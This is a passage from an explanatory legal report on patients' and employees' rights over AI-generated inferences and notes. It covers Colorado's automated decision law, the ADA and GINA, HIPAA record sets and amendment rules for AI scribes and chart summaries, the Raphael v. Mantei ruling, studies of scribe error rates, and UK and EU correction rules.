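This will change slightly on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI act, which never took effect, with a law on automated decisions that does cover employees. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an employer must describe the software's role within 30 days if software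 materially influenced a decision against someone on matters such as access to a job or pay. The person can request a correction of factually incorrect data and a human review.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) exempts much of what Dana's agent does. Its final text excludes routine scheduling and software that only summarizes information for a human reader. The second exclusion ends when the software produces a score, prediction "or other inference that materially influences an outcome or a decision". So the summary to Dana's manager is exempt if it only leads a colleague to cover her Tuesdays, but may lose its exemption if the hint about her health leads the manager to deny her a promotion. To know the exemption had ended, her employer would have to notice that half a sentence had influenced the manager. The law firm Proskauer (2026) advises employers to look at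 how staff use a tool in practice, because that will matter more than the tool's label.

The training course is a borderline case because the law covers decisions about employment opportunities, and one course may not count. Even if it does, the right to correction may not cover the guess. The bill first considered by the Colorado General Assembly expressly exempted opinions, predictions and scores, and the official summary of the enacted law still refers only to "factually incorrect" data. People can't sue under the law, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking action. The state was still writing the detailed rules this autumn, and the public could comment until 26 October, according to Captain Compliance's *Colorado Releases Draft Rules for Automated Decision-Making and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026).

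### When an employer "regards" someone as ill

Federal disability law protects Dana in both cities, for some purposes better than any privacy statute. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which applies to employers with at least 15 staff, covers people who have a disability and people whose employer regards them as having an impairment. The second group is protected if the employer acted against them because of an "actual or perceived" impairment, whether or not they are ill. Impairments that are both minor and short-lived don't count, but cancer does.

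If Dana is healthy and lost her place on the course because of the note, her employer can't use the note's error as a defense. Courts also no longer require the harm to be serious. In a 2024 sex discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that an employee needs to show only "some harm" to the terms of employment, and federal courts have since used this standard in disability cases. Losing a place on a training course would probably meet it. But people who are protected only because their employer regards them as disabled have no right to adjustments such as flexible hours.

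Her employer could reply that the training agent acted on her absences, which employers may generally consider, and not on any belief about her health. The note makes this reply harder to sustain because it shows that her calendar led to a guess about cancer, which then led to the decision. The employer might also argue that only its software regarded her as ill. That argument is weak for the same reason it fails under the GDPR, which is that the company chose to let the software's conclusion decide who got a place.

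Vendors may be liable too. In June 2026 a federal court in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its software unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The alleged grounds include disability, race and age. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers who discussed the ruling on a podcast, stress that the court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

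If the patient is Dana's father, she has different protection. The ADA forbids employers to disadvantage someone because of a relative's "known disability", but it less clearly covers a guess about a relative than a guess about Dana herself. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act may cover the guess instead. It treats a relative's illness as genetic information about the employee, even if the illness isn't inherited, and forbids employers to request such information or use it in decisions about staff. The act makes an exception for employers that obtain the information inadvertently. Dana's employer could probably claim this exception the first time its agent made such a guess, but not if it left the agent running unchanged.

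The ADA is much less useful if the note has not yet led to any decision. It bars employers from asking employees medical questions unless the questions are job-related and necessary, and it requires employers to keep the answers confidential. But reading someone's taxi receipts may not count as asking a medical question. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), an employer emailed an absent worker to find out what was going on, and he replied that he had severe migraines. An appeals court held that the email was not a medical inquiry because the employer hadn't known he was ill, so the ADA did not require the company to keep his answer confidential. By that reasoning, the hint to Dana's manager would not break the ADA's confidentiality rule, since nobody asked Dana anything.

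Dana also needs to learn about the note in time. In both states she normally has 300 days from the decision to file a complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In Sacramento, she could first use her right of access to obtain the note, then attach it to her complaint. In Denver, she would have to complain based only on suspicion and hope that the investigation, or a later lawsuit, uncovered the note.

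## Is an AI-written summary part of the medical record?

Suppose that Dana does have cancer and that her hospital uses AI too. Before her appointment, an agent reads her chart and shows the oncologist a short summary that includes the sentence "Patient has probably stopped taking her anti-nausea tablets." The agent inferred this from her refill dates. The oncologist reads the summary, decides to prescribe a different drug and closes the window. During the visit, an ambient scribe (software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note) produces an audio recording, a transcript and a draft note. The oncologist corrects and signs the note, which mentions the new prescription but not the agent's guess.

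HIPAA protects all of this material from improper disclosure, but Dana can see and ask to amend only what is in her designated record set. That set certainly includes the signed note, but it may not include the guess that changed her treatment.

### Information that the hospital creates

HIPAA's definition of health information, which the law firm Bricker Graydon reproduces in *HIPAA Regulations*, covers anything "created or received by" a health care provider that relates to a person's past, present or future health, in any form. It makes no exception for guesses or text written by software. The sentence about the tablets is therefore protected health information as soon as the hospital's agent writes it, even if it is false. The definition also mentions employers, but that doesn't bring the note at Dana's workplace under the Privacy Rule.

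Scribes usually come from outside companies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a contractor that "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" protected health information for a hospital is a business associate. Gerke and Simon (2025) conclude in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* that a scribe company is likely to be one. HHS, the US health department, extends the right of access to records that a business associate maintains on the hospital's behalf, so the hospital can't refuse Dana a record just because it is on the scribe company's server.

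Patients may not know what copies a vendor has. According to Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026), patients have accused two Californian health organisations of sending recorded conversations to the external servers of the scribe company Abridge without proper consent. In *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, Van Alstin reports a similar suit alleging that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products. These allegations concern consent and use, not patients' access, but if they are true, Abridge might still have a copy of a recording after the hospital deleted its own.

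### Records used to make decisions

The eCFR, the federal government's online text of the regulation, defines the designated record set in *§ 164.501 Definitions*. For a hospital or clinic, the set consists of medical and billing records, plus any other records used "in whole or in part" to make decisions about individuals. Health insurers' sets also include their enrolment, payment, claims and case management records. HIPAA Journal traces the designated record set to the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal agencies' files, and explains that a record needs to fit only one of the categories. A signed note therefore counts even if nobody reads it again, and a record outside the chart counts if staff use it to make decisions.

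The regulation defines a record as "any item, collection, or grouping of information" that includes protected health information and that a provider maintains, collects, uses or disseminates. A paragraph on the oncologist's screen easily fits that definition. The summary must also belong to a group of records "maintained by or for" the hospital, which is harder to show. If the text disappeared when the oncologist closed the window, the hospital arguably never maintained it, and Dana would have nothing to request. The hospital wouldn't have to run the agent again, because HHS doesn't require providers to create new analyses in response to a request. A second run might also produce a different summary.

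But software often saves what it generates. If the agent kept a copy of the summary, Dana has a good argument that it is in her designated record set, because the oncologist used it to choose a drug. The definition doesn't require the summary to be filed in the chart. HHS's general guidance on access also includes records that a provider uses to make decisions about any patients, even if the provider didn't use them for the patient who is asking. So if the hospital's doctors routinely rely on these summaries, Dana may not have to prove that hers affected her prescription.

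The summary's sentence about the tablets states a conclusion that isn't in the chart and may be wrong, because Dana may have had tablets left over from an earlier prescription. The hospital could reply that the oncologist relied on the refill dates, which Dana can already see, and that the summary only pointed to them, much as a search result would. That reply is reasonable for a summary that restates the chart, but it doesn't fit this sentence well.

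### From the recording to the vendor's logs

Hospitals have to classify each product of an AI-assisted visit separately.

| Product | Mostly settled | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Audio recording | The hospital need not make one, or keep it after transcription | Whether a stored recording counts if staff use it only to write the note |
| Transcript | HIPAA sets no period for keeping it | Whether it counts if a clinician consults it after the visit |
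| Unsigned draft | It counts if staff use it to make decisions about care | Whether correcting a draft is such a use |
| Signed note | It counts | Nothing important |
| Chart summary, read and discarded | The hospital need not recreate it | Whether a copy that the software saved counts |
| Risk score | It counts if staff use it to decide on a patient's care, but not if they use it only for general planning | How much influence on a decision is enough |
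| Vendor's logs | The patient can see the chart entries that the logs copy | Whether prompts and confidence scores count |

The federal position on recordings dates from 2002, long before AI scribes, when HHS said that providers need not record conversations or keep recordings after transcription, but that recordings they keep and use to make decisions about a person may be part of the designated record set. In HHS's example, members have no right to tapes of an insurer's telephone advice line if the insurer keeps them only to review its customer service. By analogy, a recording that only helps a doctor write the note is probably outside the set. That would change if the oncologist replayed it a week later to check Dana's side effects before adjusting her dose.

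ONC, the federal health IT office, says in *FAQ Topics* that unsigned drafts may not be appropriate to disclose until they are final, but that a draft staff use to make decisions about a patient's care is in the designated record set. A law firm's summary of this advice is on JD Supra. Suppose Dana phones with a fever the morning after her visit, before the oncologist has signed the note, and a nurse reads the draft to decide whether she should come in. The draft is now in the designated record set, including any mistakes the oncologist later removes.

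A risk score can count as part of the record even if it never appears in the chart. If a hospital uses scores to choose which patients get a follow-up call, it is making decisions about individuals. If it uses them only to estimate how many beds it will need, they resemble the business planning records that HHS excludes from the right of access. Dana's right of access would get her the score but probably not an explanation of it, because HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to write one. European law entitles people to more explanation when a score leads to a significant automated decision.

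Lawyers have written more about audit logs, which record who opened a patient's file, than about AI logs. Hall Render's *Health Care Privacy Law Takeaways for a Compliant 2026* (2026) argues that patients have no right to audit logs because they contain no medical information and aren't used in treatment. This argument doesn't apply well to a scribe vendor's logs, which may hold the full transcript, several drafts and the prompts. Medical content alone doesn't put these logs in the designated record set, but the hospital would need to show that nobody used them to make decisions about patients.

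Patients have no right under HIPAA to see psychotherapy notes, which a mental health professional records to document or analyse a counselling session and keeps separate from the rest of the record. The definition covers notes "in any medium", so a therapist might claim that an AI scribe's transcript qualifies if it is stored apart from the chart. A patient could answer that the exception covers notes the therapist recorded, not a verbatim transcript made by software. Either way, the exception doesn't cover summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan or progress, which make up most of what a scribe drafts.

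### Raphael v. Mantei

A Washington State court has ruled on one of these products, the recording. Gail Renee Raphael last met with her primary care doctor in a telehealth visit in March 2026, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. The fullest public account is Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, published by the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA's litigation centre had supported the clinic in court, and the article calls the ruling a win for physicians.

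The doctor, who worked at The Vancouver Clinic, had tried and failed to find a rheumatologist to treat Raphael. They discussed this during the visit, and at the end the doctor told Raphael that she was withdrawing as her physician. The clinic used an outside company's scribe service, DAX, which recorded the conversation. Raphael asked for the recording and later sought a preliminary injunction in Clark County Superior Court.

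She relied on Washington's Uniform Health Care Information Act, which gives a provider at most 15 working days after a written request to let a patient examine or copy their "recorded healthcare information". The act exempts information that the provider compiled and that is "solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes". The clinic said the recording was only for administrative purposes.

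The AMA's litigation centre and the state's medical and hospital associations filed a brief supporting this view. They compared the recording to dictation and handwritten jottings, which doctors have long used to prepare notes and which patients don't receive. They argued that only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgment or is used to provide care. A ruling for Raphael would have given patients a new kind of preliminary material, generated by software.

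On 7 August 2026 the court agreed. It took the ordinary meaning of "administrative purpose" to be "for the internal operation or use of an institution". Doctors at the clinic use the recording to help write up visits, which is time-consuming, so the court held that the recording served an administrative purpose and was exempt.

The ruling has practical advantages. Raphael could still get the signed note, which later doctors will rely on. If patients had a right to recordings, clinics could start deleting them within minutes, and then nobody could check a disputed note.

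The legal reasoning is easier to criticise. The court's definition of "administrative purpose" is so broad that it could cover most of what a clinic keeps, including the signed note, which staff also use internally. The exception also contains the word "solely", and a recording made to help write an accurate note arguably isn't solely administrative, because the next doctor will act on that note, which makes writing it part of treating the patient. The comparison with dictation is imperfect too, because dictation contains what the doctor chose to say afterwards, while the recording contains what both people said, including the patient's description of her symptoms. The associations are right that a recording isn't a doctor's considered judgment, but neither is much of the recorded health information that the right of access covers, such as a temperature reading.

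This was a trial court's decision about one state's statute, so other courts need not follow it. There appears to be no public report of an appeal. The decision also doesn't settle what HIPAA requires. HIPAA overrides state laws that give patients less access, so the Washington exception wouldn't protect a clinic whose recordings were in the designated record set. But patients can't sue under HIPAA and have to complain to HHS instead. HHS (2026) announced its 55th enforcement action over access complaints in August.

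### What hospitals keep

UCSF Health, the University of California, San Francisco's hospital system, publishes a patient policy on AI scribes. A clinician needs the patient's permission to use the scribe, and reviews and edits the draft before it enters the record. Nobody else can see the draft before then. The hospital describes recordings as a temporary aid outside both the official medical record and the designated record set, and deletes them within 30 days. It doesn't give patients copies and generally doesn't let them make their own recordings. A patient who disagrees with the note can usually compare it only with their memory of the visit.

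This policy fits what HHS said in 2002, provided that UCSF's clinicians don't use the recordings to make decisions. The deletion period also makes the legal question less important in practice, because a recording could be gone before UCSF had to answer a request for it. Under HIPAA, a provider normally has 30 days to answer an access request, and the right of access lasts only as long as the provider maintains the information in the designated record set, as an HHS enforcement notice explains.

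Deleting recordings early protects patients as well as hospitals, because a recording may include remarks about relatives or other private matters that a doctor would leave out of the note. But Gerke and Simon warn that once the recording is gone, a doctor relying on memory may be unable to find errors in the transcript, and false information could stay in the chart.

Two lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, which advises health systems, have proposed ways to sort the rest. James Flynn asks whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. Alaap Shah would put content that a clinician has reviewed in the medical record, apply a retention policy to drafts and advisory output, and keep system logs and confidence scores in separate technical files. These approaches appear to give different answers for Dana's summary. Flynn's test would put it in the record because it informed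 the choice of drug, while Shah would leave it to the retention policy because it was advisory output. Flynn warns that keeping too much creates risks in litigation. That is a sensible concern for a hospital's lawyer, but it is not a valid reason under HIPAA to refuse a patient access to their records. However a hospital organises its files, the designated record set depends on how staff used the information.

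### Information blocking

A separate federal law forbids "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to, or exchange or use of, electronic health information. ASTP/ONC's *Information Blocking 101 Review* (2026), a slide deck from the federal health IT office, explains that this information is the electronic part of the designated record set, except for psychotherapy notes and material prepared for legal proceedings. If Dana's saved summary is in the set, the hospital may break both laws by withholding it, but if it isn't, neither law helps her get it.

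The law on information blocking is stricter about delay. In the slides' example, a provider that could give a patient same-day access but chooses to take several days is likely to be interfering with access. But a provider breaks the law only if it knows that its practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere. As long as the status of AI drafts and summaries is unclear, a hospital that refuses to release them on its lawyers' advice can plausibly say it lacked that knowledge.

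The law holds companies that develop certified health software to a stricter standard, under which they are liable if they should have known their practice was likely to interfere. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while a hospital can lose three quarters of its annual increase in Medicare payment rates. The law covers a company that sells both a certified records system and a scribe, but probably not one whose only product is an uncertified scribe. There are exceptions, for example to prevent harm or protect privacy, but a hospital that qualifies for one must still comply with HIPAA's right of access.

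Both sets of rules may change. In December 2025 HHS proposed tightening the exceptions to information blocking (McDermott Will & Schulte, *ASTP relaxes certification criteria, tightens info blocking exceptions*, 2026). In March 2026 Hall Render expected final versions of these and of pending HIPAA changes later in the year. No federal guidance under either law yet specifically classifies ambient recordings or AI chart summaries. In August 2025 HHS revised its answer on what the designated record set contains (Dinsmore, *HIPAA FAQs Updated to Support “Make Health Tech Great Again” Initiative*), but the new text doesn't mention AI. NCVHS, a federal advisory committee on health data, lists in its April 2026 meeting summary a recommendation that HHS ask for more information on AI and privacy (NCVHS, 2026), which suggests that detailed rules are not coming soon.

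Federal officials have been quicker to address AI that reads records than AI that writes them. According to Hooper Lundy's *ONC Releases New Information Blocking FAQs* (2025), a provider or developer may be blocking information if it interferes with an AI agent's ability to access health records. Dana could therefore have her own agent collect her signed notes and look for signs of what the hospital's agent had inferred. Her agent might make the same wrong inference about the tablets from the new prescription and the refill dates.

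## How can a patient correct an error that AI put in the record?

Dana can read the oncologist's signed note and check it for mistakes. Nearly a third of US physician practices use AI scribes, according to KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?*, which advises patients to review their visit summaries and contact the practice about errors. HIPAA gives patients a right to ask for an amendment, but the hospital decides whether to make it, and the wrong sentence usually stays in the record with a correction attached.

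### Errors in the drafts

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of its drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of the drafts left out something the physician would have included. The software made something up in 11.5 percent, and in 9.3 percent it wrongly included or misattributed something that came up in the visit, such as a spouse's anxiety medication recorded as the patient's. About 5 percent of the drafts contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians were volunteers rating their own visits, usually on the same day, so they knew what people had said but may have overlooked some errors.

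In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial AI scribes. An AI model listed 13,678 possible errors in the resulting 565 notes and discarded the less important ones, leaving 5,898. Two models then tried to refute each of these, and 618 survived. At least one of the surviving errors appeared in 31 percent of the notes. Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination. Others gave the patient an invented name or sex, though this might happen less often in a hospital where the scribe can read the patient's file. One scribe recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's.

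The 31 percent depends heavily on how strict the reviewing models were. When the researchers repeated the review on a fifth of the notes, the models confirmed 9 percent of the possible errors under a strict instruction and 79 percent under a lenient one. The share of those notes with a confirmed error ranged from 28 to 97 percent. Two clinicians who checked separate samples agreed with nearly all the errors that the models had confirmed. They also thought that all 13 possible errors the models had rejected in their samples were real. Either the strict count is too low or clinicians tend to accept whatever a checker flags.

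Error rates per sentence look much lower. In a vendor-affiliated study that Fox and colleagues cite, 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47 percent of nearly 13,000 sentences in AI-written notes. But if errors occur independently, a 30-sentence note has about a 36 percent chance of containing some invented content. The doctors also found that the notes omitted 3.45 percent of transcript sentences.

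Doctors make mistakes in notes too. Another vendor's study found hallucinations in 31 percent of its AI notes and 20 percent of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits.

### What doctors catch before signing

There is less evidence on how many of these errors remain after a doctor's review. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words in a draft and left 15 percent of drafts untouched. Some of the untouched drafts were presumably fine, since physicians had no concerns about two thirds of those they rated. But the average share of words changed ranged from 2 to 69 percent across physicians using the same software.

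In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, where 56 of 126 respondents used AI for documentation at least weekly. These users estimated that they checked 70 percent of the output line by line, and 64 percent of them had encountered an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. Most used ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries, so the results may not apply to AI scribes, and respondents may have overstated how carefully they check.

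AI drafts read fluently but can contain inventions and omissions serious enough to change a patient's treatment, according to *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in health care. That fluency probably makes a sentence about the wrong person easy to miss.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) hints at which errors get past clinicians. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the AI-written replies to patients that clinicians used, and 0.69 in those they discarded. The drafts they used were less likely to contain another patient's data. They were slightly more likely to fail to tell a patient to seek urgent care, but clinicians used only 132 drafts, so this difference amounts to one or two messages.

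Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page is wrong. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that the doctor has to remember what is missing, which brings back some of the work the scribe was supposed to save. A second AI model may not help, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that these models also miss omissions.

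The doctor may also be unable to recognise an error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note, and the other carried 12. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language has only the interpreter's version to compare the note with.

### The right to amend

Dana can ask the hospital to amend anything in her designated record set, roughly the records she may see, under section 164.526 of the HIPAA regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Amendment of protected health information*, 2020). The hospital may require a written request with a reason if it tells patients so in advance. It must act within 60 days, but can extend this once by up to 30 days if it explains the delay in writing.

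The hospital may refuse on any of four grounds:

- It did not create the information, unless Dana gives a reasonable basis to believe that whoever did is no longer available to amend it.
- The information is not part of the designated record set.
- Dana would have no right to inspect it, as with psychotherapy notes.
- The information is accurate and complete.

If the hospital agrees, it must identify the affected records and, at a minimum, append the amendment or link to it. It must tell Dana and ask her whom else to notify. It must also make reasonable efforts to send the amendment to the people she names and to anyone else, including contractors such as the scribe company, that it knows has the information and might rely on it to her detriment. Any other hospital, clinic or insurer covered by HIPAA that receives this notice must amend its own copy in the same way.

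If the hospital refuses, it must give its reason in plain language and explain how to complain. Dana can then submit a statement of disagreement, though the hospital may set a reasonable limit on its length. If the hospital writes a rebuttal, it must give her a copy. It must attach her request, its refusal, her statement and any rebuttal to the disputed record, and include them or an accurate summary whenever it discloses that information again. If she doesn't submit a statement, her request and the refusal accompany future disclosures only if she asks.

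The rule doesn't require the hospital to delete anything, with good reason, since a later doctor may need to know what an earlier one believed when choosing a treatment. Under the GDPR, by contrast, Dana could have her employer's note about cancer erased.

### The brother's drinking

Suppose the oncologist asked Dana about her family, and she said her brother used to drink heavily. The scribe wrote "history of alcohol misuse" in the section about Dana, and the oncologist signed the note. A month later, the hospital's agent repeated the phrase in a summary of her chart. The hospital sent the summary to a pain specialist, and to her health insurer with a request to pay for a strong painkiller. The specialist is now reluctant to prescribe the drug, and the insurer has asked for more evidence that it is safe.

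Dana should start with the hospital, since the error began there. The note is in her designated record set, and the hospital's own doctor signed it. The hospital could plausibly refuse only on the ground that the statement is accurate. The recording would show whether it is, but a hospital that deletes recordings within 30 days, as UCSF does, could delete it before it has to answer her. When she requests the amendment, she could also ask the hospital to keep the recording. Without it, the hospital has to weigh her word against a note that the oncologist may barely remember checking.

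The correction can say "The patient has no history of alcohol misuse," which fixes the error without mentioning her brother. Writing "This refers to the patient's brother" would put his drinking in her chart, where he can't easily see it or object. The oncologist may still want to record a family history of alcohol problems, which can be medically relevant, but can do so without saying which relative had them.

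The hospital must also amend the summary if it is in the designated record set, which is likely because the hospital used it to request treatment. Dana should ask for this explicitly, because whoever corrects the original note may not know the summary exists.

Next, Dana needs to know who received the error. HIPAA entitles patients to a list of some of a hospital's disclosures over the previous six years, but the list leaves out those for treatment and payment, so it would omit both the specialist and the insurer. Dana knows about both because they asked her about alcohol. If the summary also went to a pharmacy or a rehabilitation clinic, she would have to rely on the hospital to know this and tell them about the error.

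If Dana goes to the specialist first, the specialist can refuse to amend the summary because the hospital created it. Once the hospital sends notice of its amendment, the specialist has to amend their copy. The specialist may also have written a new note, such as "Patient has a history of alcohol misuse, per referral." Dana can ask the specialist directly to amend that note, since the specialist created it. The specialist could reply that the note accurately reports the referral, but it is incomplete without the correction because a reader will take it as a statement about Dana.

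The insurer must also amend its copy after the hospital notifies it, provided the summary is among the records it uses for claims or other decisions about Dana. The amendment doesn't oblige the insurer to reconsider a refusal to pay for the painkiller, so Dana would need to appeal separately and attach the correction. If the hospital had sent the summary to a life insurer with her authorization, the hospital would still have to make reasonable efforts to pass on the amendment, but HIPAA wouldn't require the life insurer to do anything with it.

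If the hospital refuses the amendment, neither the specialist nor the insurer has to change its copy. Dana's statement of disagreement would accompany later disclosures of the alcohol entry, but the hospital wouldn't have to send it to those who already have the summary. Some standard electronic transactions between providers and insurers have no room for such a statement, in which case the hospital may send it separately. Dana could send the statement to both recipients herself, and complain to the US health department.

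### Who created an AI draft?

A hospital would have a weak argument that the scribe company's software, rather than the hospital, created the alcohol entry. The company drafts notes on the hospital's behalf, and the oncologist adopted the sentence by signing the note. HIPAA also requires the hospital's contract with the company to provide for amendments, which would make little sense if using a contractor released the hospital from making them.

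Tovino (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, considers a case in which ChatGPT writes an incorrect medical history that spreads through a patient's treatment and billing. She asks whether the patient can amend it, and whether privacy law regulates ChatGPT or only the physician who used it. If the physician is subject to HIPAA and puts the summary in the chart, the patient should be able to ask that physician for an amendment, even if HIPAA doesn't cover the company behind the model.

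The answer is less clear when an agent combines records from several places. Suppose the hospital's agent copied the alcohol entry into a summary from the file of a clinic that Dana visited years ago. The rule lets patients ask to amend "protected health information or a record", so Dana could ask the hospital to amend the summary it created, and the hospital could reply that the underlying information is the clinic's. If the clinic has closed, the exception for unavailable sources should help her. If it is open, the hospital may send her there first, even though its own agent copied the entry.

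### Can a prediction be accurate and complete?

The hospital's agent wrote "Patient has probably stopped taking her anti-nausea tablets", which it inferred from refill dates. This entry is harder to correct than the one about alcohol. Even if Dana was still taking leftover tablets, the hospital could say the entry is accurate because most patients with those refill dates have stopped.

The hospital may refuse Dana's request on this ground only if the information is both accurate and complete. A guess that leaves out her leftover tablets is incomplete, even if it was reasonable given the refill dates. She can ask the hospital to add that she had leftover tablets without proving that the software miscalculated the probability.

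As under the GDPR, a bare score is harder to dispute, because Dana may have no missing fact to add. If she does have one, the rule doesn't explicitly require the hospital to rerun the software with the corrected data.

An AI summary can also introduce an error by stating a doctor's provisional judgment as fact. If a doctor notes a suspected ulcer and later finds gallstones, the note is still an accurate record of the suspicion, but a summary that omits the word "suspected" is inaccurate.

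### Summaries made from old copies

Suppose the hospital accepts Dana's request and links a correction to the signed note. In the spring, its agent summarizes her chart again. The note still contains the words "history of alcohol misuse," and the correction is in a separate document. A person who opens the note will probably see the link, but software that searches the chart for "alcohol" may retrieve the original sentence without the correction. If it finds the phrase in the note, the first summary and the specialist's letter, it may also count one mistake as three pieces of evidence.

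If the specialist wrote the letter before receiving the correction and sent it to the hospital, the hospital's file now contains the alcohol entry in a document the hospital didn't create. The hospital could refuse to amend the letter and tell Dana to ask the specialist instead.

The rule covers future disclosures more explicitly when the hospital refuses a correction than when it accepts one. If the hospital refuses and Dana submits a statement, the statement or an accurate summary of it must accompany every later disclosure of the disputed information. If an agent sent out the alcohol entry without either, the hospital would be breaking the rule. If the hospital accepts, it must append the amendment and notify those who may rely on the old version, but the rule does not specifically address later summaries. The people who wrote it probably assumed that anyone who copied the record would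 copy the amendment too.

Hospitals can reduce the risk by marking the old sentence as withdrawn in a form that software can recognise, and by preventing agents from reading withdrawn text. Clinicians could still open the original. The hospital would also need to regenerate or withdraw any saved summary that contains the error. If a new summary repeats the error, Dana may have to make another request, and the hospital would again have up to 60 days to act, or 90 with an extension.

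### Who answers for a signed note?

The doctor who signs a note is normally responsible for its content, whoever or whatever drafted it. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* bases this on precedent and adds that there are no established standards for recording how software produced a note. So if the alcohol entry harms Dana, it may be hard to show whether the scribe wrote it or the oncologist added it while editing. The hospital's contract with the vendor may determine who ultimately pays, but such contracts are usually confidential.

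*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents from several countries that bear on AI scribes, 13 of them directly. Atiku found that they commonly treat AI text as provisional until a clinician reviews it, which he calls the "drafting fiction". They rely on that review as the main safeguard but don't define the support a clinician needs to catch errors in a particular visit. Atiku wants future guidance to set a reasonable standard of checking and give clinicians protected time for it. Without this, the oncologist is responsible for a check she may have had two minutes to do between patients.

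The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI for "diagnostic purposes", including recommending treatment from a patient's record, but they must review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards and tell patients that they use it. The act gives patients no right to sue, but the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one, and $250,000 if somebody knowingly used health information for financial gain. Regulators can discipline anyone who breaks the law three or more times, as they could for breaking a licensing law.

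It isn't clear that the Texas law covers AI scribes, since writing up a conversation is not obviously a diagnostic purpose. An earlier version of the bill applied to AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to ensure the data was accurate. An amendment replaced that duty with the reference to the board's standards. The final text can still be read to cover scribes indirectly, because a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis must review "all records created with artificial intelligence", which could include notes that a separate scribe drafted.

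The standards don't mention AI drafts. The Texas Medical Board's *Medical Records* rule requires a complete record of each visit and current, accurate information in any fields that software pre-fills. A correction must show its date and author, and the original text must stay legible. So a Texas doctor who deleted the alcohol entry without a trace would break the rule, even though Dana might prefer a full deletion.

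The same Texas law lets a provider change a patient's recorded biological sex only to fix a clerical error or after a diagnosis of a sexual development disorder. Fox and colleagues found that scribes sometimes invent a patient's sex, and a provider could presumably correct that as a clerical error.

### Corrections in the UK and the EU

In England, a patient can ask for a correction in person or in writing, and the organisation should make an agreed change within a month, according to NHS England's *Amending patient and service user records*. Staff must leave the original entry readable, because other professionals may have relied on it, and add a note that the information is inaccurate and should no longer be taken into account. This instruction is more explicit than HIPAA's duty to append or link, and a summarizing agent could follow it.

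If a professional believes an entry is correct, it stays and the patient can add a note of disagreement. *Should I delete an entry from a patient's records at their request?*, advice from the MDU, which defends UK doctors, says a working diagnosis should stay even if it later proved wrong. Family doctors have slightly more discretion. Londonwide LMCs' *Amending medical records* says they can remove information at a patient's request if there are no clinical or legal reasons to keep it, but they must record who deleted it and when.

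Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that NHS England developed new guidance on scribes with input from the ICO and published it in April 2026. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, staff must check a scribe's notes before adding them to the record and are responsible for their accuracy.

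*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing electronic health records. Its preamble counts inferred data as health data. Patients will be able to request corrections online. The organisation responsible for the record handles these requests under the GDPR's ordinary right to rectification, checking with a health professional where appropriate.

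| | US (HIPAA) | England | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | 60 days, or 90 with an extension | One month | One month as a rule, under the GDPR |
| When patients can add their own text | After a refusal | After a refusal | At any time, marked as theirs |
| Original entry | Stays, with the amendment attached | Normally stays readable | Patients can't change what professionals wrote |

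The European regulation would also help Dana with problems that the amendment process does not solve. She could restrict which professionals see the alcohol entry while the hospital considered her request, and they would not be told that she had done so. A doctor could still obtain restricted data in an emergency. For at least three years, she could also see who had opened her record through the shared system, when, and what they had looked at. This log would show the specialist's access, which the HIPAA list of disclosures would have left out, but not a summary that the hospital had emailed.

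Most of these rights will start in March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in March 2031 for test results and discharge reports. The alcohol entry would probably fall under the earlier date, because patient summaries include "social history observations related to health". From then on, the record must show which professional and organisation entered each piece of data, and when. The regulation doesn't require the record to show whether software drafted the entry, though member states may require this.

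## Should people have a right to reasonable inferences?

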